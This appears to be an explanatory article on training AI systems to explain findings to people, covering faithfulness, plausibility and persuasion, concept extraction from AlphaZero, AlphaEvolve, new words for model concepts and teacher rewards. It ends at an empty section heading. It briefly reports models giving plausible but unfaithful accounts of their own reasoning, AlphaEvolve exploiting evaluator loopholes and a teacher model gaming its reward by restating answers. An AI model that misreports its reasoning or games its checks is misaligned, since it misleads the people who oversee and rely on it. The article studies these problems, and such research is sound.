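# Training machines to explain their findings to people: faithfulness, usefulness and how to test for both

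## What it means for a machine to explain a finding

AI systems now produce correct results that people do not understand. A *finding* is a result that a system has learned or established but its human audience does not yet know. Explaining a finding means giving people an account from which they can learn it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was. Twelve days after the announcement, *The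 Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation for human readers, which still lacks one arithmetic bound.

### Three things people ask for

Someone who asks for an explanation of such a result may want to know why it is true, why the system gave this answer, or how the system found it. Everyday language does little to distinguish these questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". For example, physics explains how planets came to be spherical, while ball bearings are spherical because a designer had a use for that shape. Miller also distinguishes a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an account of how the decision was actually reached.

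Different facts make each explanation correct. An account of why a result is true answers to the subject matter. For a theorem the argument has to be valid, and it need not resemble the machine's own proof at all. An account of why the system gave this answer has to match the computation behind the answer: if it names one feature of the input as decisive, the answer should really depend on that feature. An account of how the system came upon the result has to match a history, including what the system trained on, which approaches it tried, and how far a person steered it. (Alpöge, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026), guided Claude towards the right mathematical approach.)

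An explanation of a chess engine's choice can be right about the chess but wrong about how the engine chose. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), which presents a method for putting an engine's choices into words, uses a position from a 2019 game between Viswanathan Anand and Magnus Carlsen. Anand moved a pawn to d4, but Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, ranks a different pawn move, c4, first. Suppose a hypothetical commentator writes, "Stockfish prefers c4 because White's king then comes under pressure." Anyone can check whether the king comes under pressure by playing out the moves that follow, but that doesn't show why Stockfish prefers c4. The engine searches through possible continuations, assigns a number to each resulting position, and picks the move whose continuation scores best. Nothing in that process has to correspond to the idea of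 pressure on a king, so the commentator may have misdescribed the engine's reasons even if the king does come under pressure. The sentence "Stockfish's search gave c4 the higher score" would describe the engine correctly, but it wouldn't help a reader understand the chess.

An explanation can be wrong about the system's history even when the rest of it is right. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) says that people wrote the rules Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, whereas AlphaZero's network learned purely by playing against itself. A commentator who credited one of AlphaZero's ideas to the games of past masters would be wrong about its origin, even if the idea was sound.

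Press and Golubev's score tests whether the chess ideas hold, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A statement can be true of a position without explaining why the best move is good. In one of their positions, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the boards that follow the best move and false of the boards that follow a weaker one. But it is also true of nearby boards where the player has since lost the advantage, so it cannot be what the advantage consists of. Press and Golubev call such statements brittle. They test each proposed idea on 24 boards that the explainer has not seen: eight that keep the advantage, eight that follow the weaker move and eight near misses. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. When they simply asked eight language models for ideas, the models' average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Fluent commentary on why a move is good is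 therefore often wrong about the chess, whether or not it matches the engine's reasoning.

### The machinery

A *language model* is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. Its developers train it on large amounts of text instead of programming its behaviour directly, and in training it develops its own ways of solving problems. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) locates these in the billions of computations behind every word. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in those computations. Researchers can alter activations as well as read them. Anthropic's researchers had Claude complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found the word "rabbit" represented in its internal state before the second line began, and when they subtracted that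 part of the state, Claude ended the line with "habit". A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people or programs score highly.

A *self-explanation* is a model's account of why it produced its own answer or behaviour. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it should not be treated as a first-hand report, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without special access to information about that process. Whether training can provide such access is an open question that has to be tested by experiment.

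### Faithful, plausible, persuasive, useful

Four words describe what an explanation may achieve, and an explanation can have any of these properties without the others.

- A self-explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what drove the model's answer or behaviour.
- An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful or true.
- An explanation is *persuasive* if it makes readers more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right.
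- An explanation is *useful* if it measurably improves what people can predict, do or judge.

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility owes most to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated the two. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They also noted that some authors wrote "persuasiveness" where others wrote "plausibility". Persuasiveness and plausibility are worth separating, because an explanation that includes a warning that the evidence is weak may sound entirely right and still make readers less willing to accept the answer.

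An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths in the computation, one that roughly estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is correct about arithmetic and would help a child who wanted to know why the answer is 95, but it is false as an account of what Claude did. A faithful explanation would describe both the estimate and the exact digit, and most readers would probably find it odder.

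A model's explanations can sometimes reveal a problem without researchers having to look inside the model. Zhao and Daumé (2025) give an example in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*. The task is to decide whether a hotel review is truthful or deceptive. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produced one explanation for the verdict "truthful" and another for "deceptive", and both cited the review's heavy use of positive language. Either explanation is plausible alone, but evidence that supports both verdicts equally gives no reason to pick one of them. Zhao and Daumé hold that a faithful explanation must at least count against the verdict the model did not give.

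They measured this by comparing the odds that a model assigns to its verdict with and without the explanation alongside the review. An explanation that supports the verdict should raise those odds. On hotel and product reviews, between 62% and 86% of the explanations from three models (Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5) were inconsistent. These models are small and now old, so the percentages are no guide to current ones. Failing the test counts against an explanation's faithfulness, but an explanation can pass and still misreport what drove the verdict.

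An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered to a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is right, yet every highlight is a false claim about the model. The example is deliberately extreme, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever explanations merely look better for right answers. Better decisions by users are therefore no evidence of faithfulness.

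A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who receives it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation can track a model's decision process accurately but be too technical to act on. They add that a model can give a wrong answer and a faithful account of how it went wrong, which is what someone looking for the error would want. A wrong answer with a persuasive explanation is more dangerous, because it leaves the reader's judgement worse than before. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was incorrect.

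Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. On their account, readers' judgments measure plausibility instead. Readers are better able to judge explanations of the subject matter, though less reliably than one might expect. Press and Golubev showed fifteen titled chess masters pairs of explanations with the scores hidden. The masters chose the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time, with a confidence interval that just includes 50%, and 77.5% of the time on questions where they all agreed. Two masters looking at the same pair agreed in 63% of cases. Plausibility also depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a layperson may find an explanation full of medical terms convincing where a doctor would see the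 flaw in it.

### Why something is always left out

Anyone who explains a language model has to choose what to report, because a complete account would be too hard for people to understand. A program can print the whole computation, which would avoid an unfaithful explanation, but Zhao and Daumé call the result "impenetrable to a person". Anthropic's tracing method simplifies a great deal and captures only a fraction of the computation, yet its researchers needed a few hours to understand its output for a prompt of a few dozen words.

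When people explain things to each other, they select which causes to mention. In one example from Miller's survey, a Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car. A diagram of everything that led to the accident contains over 20 events and 30 causes, yet people who explain the accident mention only a few. Miller finds that the choice depends heavily on contrast. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Suppose a program sorts pictures of small creatures. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the answer is that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask why it chose "fly" instead of "beetle", the answer mentions the number of eyes instead of legs, because flies and beetles both have six legs.

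A good explanation depends just as much on what the listener already knows. People usually explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by pointing to faulty seals. Oxygen in the atmosphere was also a necessary cause, but they leave it out because they assume that everyone knows about it and that it was present at every other launch. The usual explanation would be incomplete for a listener who did not know that burning requires oxygen. Similarly, a proof written for a student needs to include routine steps that a specialist could supply.

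Omission carries a different risk when the explanation concerns the system. Every sentence may be true, yet the explanation may still mislead because it leaves out the factor that would have changed the answer. Selecting causes the way people do does not prevent this. Miller reports that people favour unusual and intended causes, and there is no reason to expect these to be the ones that most affected a computation. Miller also allows that an explainer who wants to create trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause. People do behave this way, but it is a poor rule for a machine whose findings nobody else understands.

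How much an explanation should leave out is partly an empirical question. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they gave all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most correct understanding of the recommender, but with a worse balance between effort and benefit. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least, and these took more effort and led to more requests for clarification. The experimenters concluded that explanations should be sound, be complete and not overwhelm people, though Miller notes that the last principle conflicts with the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the reasoning it describes and so loses information. They therefore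 expect that no method will be strictly faithful on every input, and they ask researchers to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### The order of the task

Researchers first extract the finding from the system in a form that people can learn, which may mean reading activations instead of asking the model. The explainer then fits the explanation to its audience, which determines what can be left out. If the explanation is about the system itself, researchers need a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds. They need this measure before they train a model to explain itself, because training requires a score. Any such score can reward explanations that win approval without being faithful or correct, so developers also have to guard against persuasion. Finally, they test the explanations with people and record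 what those people can predict, do or judge afterwards.

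## Getting a finding out of the machine in a form people can learn

A trained system stores what it has learned as numbers, and people cannot learn much from those numbers directly. The best solution depends on the system. If it performs better than people at some task, researchers can look for a concept in its activations and teach that concept to people through examples. If a computer can score candidate answers automatically, researchers can have the system search among objects that people can read, such as short programs or formulas. If the system makes predictions from something people can look at, such as photographs, researchers can show people pairs of examples with different predictions and ask them to describe the difference.

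### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning it must help someone solve a task and contain nothing irrelevant.

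AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search procedure. The search explores possible continuations, settles on the line of play it rates highest and leaves many worse lines behind. Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero clearly prefers one line to another, some concept accounts for the preference. They recorded the activations after each move of both lines and looked for a vector *v*, a list of numbers as long as the activation, that solves this problem:

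minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t* up to *T*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activation *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the rejected line. The product *v* · *z*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, scores how strongly the concept is present. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, leaving only the entries needed to tell the two lines apart. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies it as written. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off later in the game, because each extra constraint makes the vector less likely to fit noise.

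To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they filtered the vectors twice.

The first filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of test positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts they plot, a student trained on a small set of prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of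 ordinary training.

They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes did better on random positions as well. Some of the benefit may therefore come from prototypes being instructive in general, whatever concept they share.

The second filter tested novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted from each set of activations a list of basis vectors, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* basis vectors of either kind:

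novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if this number was positive for every *k* they tried, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. In one layer of the network, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, which suggests there was something new to find. But the score shows only that a pattern fits AlphaZero's play better than human play, and a grandmaster could still know the idea without using it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, and may be new in where and how a player applies it.

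Schut and colleagues now had vectors that passed both tests but no words for them. Some researchers train a model, called a natural language autoencoder, to describe activations in text. Schut's team instead made each prototype into a puzzle, as chess coaches do, with a position to solve and AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants had each won a world championship title of some kind. In the first phase they solved puzzles without help. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

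| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, which tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The purpose of this detour becomes clear only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If that pawn had not moved, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved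 none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept, roughly, as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully.

The players' improvement is hard to interpret because the study had no control group. They may have done better because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because AlphaZero's solutions had led them to look for unusual moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. Comparing these players with a group that had studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, as some of the AI students did, could have settled the question.

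The statistics are also weaker than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, but it comes from only four people, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

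The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and it looks for one concept per plan, though a plan may well combine several. Other researchers cannot repeat the work exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but they could try the method on Lc0, an open-source reimplementation. Later work, including Press and Golubev's, has tried to add the verbal explanations that this method lacks.

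### Searching among things people can read

Researchers can avoid having to extract a finding from the system if they decide in advance what kind of thing it may find. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. The model writes variations on a short program, the evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better programs go back to the model to build on in the next round.

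Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to search among programs. Suppose someone wants to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. FunSearch changes the program that draws the network, whereas the obvious method is to start with a random network and change one line at a time. The best network is highly symmetrical and can be described by a short program, while many mediocre ones probably cannot. A search among short programs therefore favours answers with a structure that people can recognise.

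AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, is more powerful, but its programs are often harder to read. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, using two modes. In search mode, AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for a good answer within a time limit. These programs are hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the answer itself. In generalizer mode, it must write one program that gives a good answer for every size of the problem. This is more difficult, but a successful program contains a general pattern that people can read off. Georgiev and colleagues got more interpretable programs when they showed AlphaEvolve only its earlier solutions for small cases.

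The mathematicians learned most from two related problems about grids of points. The coordinates run from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime number *p*, and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a recipe that needs at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

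points whenever *p* leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For *p* = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier result had the same first two terms and a less exact remainder. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, took AlphaEvolve's program and derived the formula with a proof, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into Lean.

The four-dimensional case better shows what people gain from a readable answer. Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, a much-studied family of cubic curves, which explained why the leftover term in the formula grows like *p* to the power 3/2. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. When they read the recipe closely, they also found that, outside one three-dimensional slice of the grid, it exactly matched a construction from a paper they had not given AlphaEvolve. They could not have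 learned this from the score, which measured only how good the answer was.

The second problem concerns Nikodym sets, in which every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. Tao replaced them by hand with simpler surfaces and added a random element, which gave a better result than AlphaEvolve's. His set leaves out about 2.44 *p*² log *p* grid points, compared with 2 *p*² log *p* for a simple random construction. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, credits the two systems with inspiring the initial ideas and describes the final proofs as entirely human. AlphaEvolve's program was useful even though its answer was not the best, because a mathematician could see the approach it used and improve on it.

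People can read a result and still learn little from it. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and matched it for 38. Its most striking result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Anyone can verify the method by working through the algebra, but the steps don't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

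This approach works only where a computer can score the answers reliably. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for instance when the evaluator checked only selected points to confirm that a function was positive. They found it good at combining standard ideas that nobody had had time to try together, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The approach also can't explain an existing system, so a hospital couldn't use a new search to find out what its image classifier has learned to detect.

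### Letting people name the difference

People can sometimes put into words what a network has picked up on if they see the right examples. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried this with a network that predicts whether a judge will jail a defendant before trial. By law the decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses. Yet the network could predict a good deal from the police photograph alone. One measure of its accuracy is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one, where 0.5 is guessing. With all the available data the figure was 0.780, and with only the photograph it was 0.625, so the face accounted for

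(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

of what the network could predict. (Another measure puts the share at 27.3%.) The prediction concerns how judges behave and has no bearing on whether the defendant is dangerous. Age, sex, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness and people's own guesses together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Something else in the photographs mattered.

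Two real faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant, so Ludwig and Mullainathan made artificial pairs. They altered a photograph to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail as much as possible while changing little else. Such altered inputs are called counterfactuals, and they show how the model's answer changes with the input. According to an account from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the pairs were used because people are worse than algorithms at finding patterns but good at spotting how two things differ. Miller also found a preference for contrasts in a survey of how people explain things to each other.

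Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online workers to interpret the pairs, because they worried that the images might work like inkblots, onto which an imaginative researcher can project anything. The workers guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy started modestly above 50% and quickly reached almost 70%. They then described the difference in their own words, and a sizeable share said it was whether the person looked well-groomed. A separate group rated real photographs for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and the workers consistently named a second feature, how heavy the face looked.

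Both features also predicted real judges' decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants at a rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the worst-groomed quarter, and for heavy faces the gap was 7 points. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

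The rise to almost 70% is good evidence that the workers learned something about the network, although real photographs would be harder because the artificial pairs exaggerate the differences. It is less certain that the named features are the ones the network responds to. Grooming, for example, could correlate with the network's predictions because well-groomed people differ from others in ways that nobody named. Whether grooming affects judges is a separate question. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge and saw randomly altered photographs. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider this result suggestive and leave a proper causal test to later research.

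The procedure needs material in which people can perceive the difference once it is large enough. It would be much harder to use on a table of protein measurements, because two rows of numbers may look equally meaningless to anyone.

### New words for machine concepts

Ludwig and Mullainathan's workers could describe what they saw in ordinary words, but nobody had a word for the chess concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in existing words makes a new concept sound like an old one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They argue that a familiar label misleads researchers. Someone who finds a part of a network that tracks whether a text is positive or negative and calls it "sentiment" can easily forget that the network's version may differ from the human one. A new word is a reminder that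 its meaning is still unknown. People can also combine it with other words to ask for more of the concept, less of it or its opposite.

The researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents that word. In one experiment, they had Gemma, a small Google model, answer questions several times and score its own answers out of 5. They then trained a new word, written as "good" with a subscript, on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good", Gemma's average score for them was 3.8. When they asked for answers that were extremely *not* "good", it was 3.2, although the training had never included "not". Reading the answers gave some idea of what the word meant. Asked for a "good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and asked for the opposite, it refused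 to give a recipe.

A word is no help until someone can use it. Giving AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre a name would not have helped the grandmaster to find it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and say that a new word works only if the learner can grasp the concept. They argue that new words are still useful, even if existing language can describe anything at enough length, because long descriptions are unwieldy. They ask the reader to imagine having to explain what a house is every time the subject comes up.

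In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple ideas, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked the model, Gemma, what each word meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples, and Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83%. Single synonyms did much worse, and the first one Gemma offered closed only 25%. The longer descriptions were not always reliable. For example, the one for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often closed only 32%.

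A description that passes this check with machines still needs a test with people, as one synonym shows. Gemma suggested "lack" for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. It has the right effect on models, but a person would learn almost nothing from it. The seven ideas were also ones that people already had, so the researchers could recognise a good description of them. For a concept that only the machine has, they would have nothing to compare a description with.

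Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest combining new words with practice. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. The player could ask questions, which the four grandmasters could not. Kim and colleagues expect such a tutor to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation would go differently and the player's replies would shape the teaching. A player who had learned the concept should at least be able to find the right move in a position the tutor had never shown them.

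## Fitting the explanation to its audience

Once researchers have put a finding in a form that people can learn, they have to choose which of the many true things about it to tell a particular reader. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, apply research on human learning to explainable AI (XAI). Because engaging with an explanation takes effort, they want designers to prioritize cases where the benefits justify the effort. A single formula can weigh this effort against what the reader learns.

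### Choosing among true explanations

Take all the true explanations of a finding, and a particular listener. The best explanation for that listener is the one with the highest value of

value = *P*(the listener passes a later test) − *k* × (minutes of reading)

Here *P* is the probability of passing after reading the explanation, and *k* is the increase in *P* needed to justify each minute of reading. The test can be any task with right and wrong answers, such as finding the best move in a chess position. It has to use new cases, because otherwise the explainer could give away the answers. It also has to measure what listeners can do, because an explainer rewarded for what they believe would learn to persuade them.

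The formula does not measure whether an explanation is true. Someone has to establish that separately, because false explanations can also improve test results, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed.

The idea comes from Bayesian models of teaching, which Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and colleagues developed. The teacher in these models predicts how a learner would revise their beliefs after seeing each possible example, then picks the examples most likely to lead to the right conclusion. To teach someone the borders of a hidden rectangle, for instance, the teacher would mark two opposite corners instead of random points inside it. Kim and colleagues point to a related theory of conversation by Michael Frank and Goodman, in which speakers choose their words after simulating how the listener would interpret them.

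The best explanation can differ between readers. As an invented example, suppose an explainer is teaching AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre. A short explanation covers only how White tempts a black pawn forward to expose the king, and later gives up the queen. A full explanation also goes through the moves one by one and shows why an exposed king is worth so much. Both are true. Readers are then tested on finding the right move in new positions, and one percentage point is deducted from their score for each minute of reading.

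| Reader | Explanation | Success rate | Reading time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Short | 10% | 2 minutes | 8 |
| Novice | Full | 45% | 15 minutes | 30 |
| Expert | Short | 60% | 1 minute | 59 |
| Expert | Full | 64% | 8 minutes | 56 |

The novice should get the full explanation and the expert the short one, although the expert would do slightly better on the test after reading the full one. The choice also depends on how many points we deduct for each minute of reading. If we deduct half a point, the full explanation scores 60 for the expert and the short one 59.5, so both readers should get the full one.

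Often the explainer does not know who is reading. If the reader is a novice with probability *p*, the full explanation beats the short one (at the original price) by

22*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.12. The explainer should therefore give the full version unless it is at least 88% sure that the reader is an expert. An expert who gets too much detail loses 3 points, but a novice who gets too little loses 22.

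### Turning the choice into a training reward

In practice, nobody has a list of all the true explanations or knows the success rates in advance. Reinforcement learning requires neither. A model writes an explanation, a student reads it, and the student's result becomes the model's reward. But this training takes a very large number of explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a teacher in 125 steps of 1,024 explanations each, far too many for people to study and be tested on. They used a second language model as the student.

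Developers usually train a large model to solve hard problems and then train smaller models on its written reasoning. Cetin and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. The large model gets no useful training signal from a problem until it solves it, and a model that solves problems well may not teach well. They therefore gave their teacher model both the question and the correct solution, and asked it only for an explanation connecting the two. This method suits explaining a finding, where the result is already known.

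To score an explanation, they showed the student the question, the explanation and the solution, in that order. They recorded how likely the student found each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. The reward has two parts:

reward = solution term − 3 × surprise term

The solution term is the average log probability that the student assigns to the solution's tokens after reading the question and the explanation. It is high when the student would probably have written the correct solution itself.

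The surprise term looks at the explanation instead. At each point, the teacher predicts the next token with the solution in view, while the student predicts it from the question and the explanation so far. The gap between the two predictions is

Σ *P*(teacher) × log [*P*(teacher) / *P*(student)]

summed over all possible next tokens, a measure known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when they agree and large when the teacher is confident of something the student finds very unlikely. The surprise term averages this gap over the whole explanation. Both terms also include a small contribution from their single worst token, so that one impossible step cannot disappear in a long average.

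The solution term is not enough on its own, because the easiest way for an explanation to make the solution likely is to state it. One sample problem is to find the range of *x*⁴ + 4*x*² + 4 when *x* is zero or more. If the explanation only states that the range starts at 4, the student can copy the answer but learns nothing that would help with another function. The surprise term penalises this, because a student that has seen only the question has little reason to expect a 4 there. An explanation that first points out that the function is smallest at *x* = 0, and then works out its value there, reaches 4 by steps the student can anticipate.

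When Cetin and colleagues removed the surprise term, the teacher did learn to repeat the solution. They then trained new students on each teacher's explanations and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions:

| What the student trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the student before training) | 39.2 |
| Explanations from a teacher without the surprise term | 34.1 |
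| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 |
| Explanations from a teacher without the worst-token parts | 47.4 |
| Explanations from the teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |

Repeated solutions left the students worse than before, but the teacher trained with the full reward produced better teaching material than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model almost a hundred times its size. Some of DeepSeek-R1's low-scoring explanations suggested checking a result on a calculator, which the students did not have.

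Cetin and colleagues also tested whether the reward predicts learning. Before any reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of over 0.89. This result is good evidence that the reward measures something useful to the student, and it does not depend on the teacher having learned to optimise the reward.

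However, the student is a model, and it learned by having its parameters adjusted on up to 17,000 explanations. Cetin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. A step to which a language model assigns high probability could still be obscure to a person, as the machine-only synonym "lack" would be. The reward also differs from the formula above because it penalizes surprising steps but hardly penalizes length, and the explanations were 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's. A human reader might not find the extra reading time worthwhile.

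Some evidence suggests that the explanations can help more than one reader. The student that supplied the reward had 7 billion parameters, but the same teacher's explanations also worked for a student with 32 billion, which averaged 73.2, compared with 71.5 for one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 7-billion and 32-billion students are both Qwen models, however, so they differ much less from each other than a model does from a person.

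### The prover-verifier game

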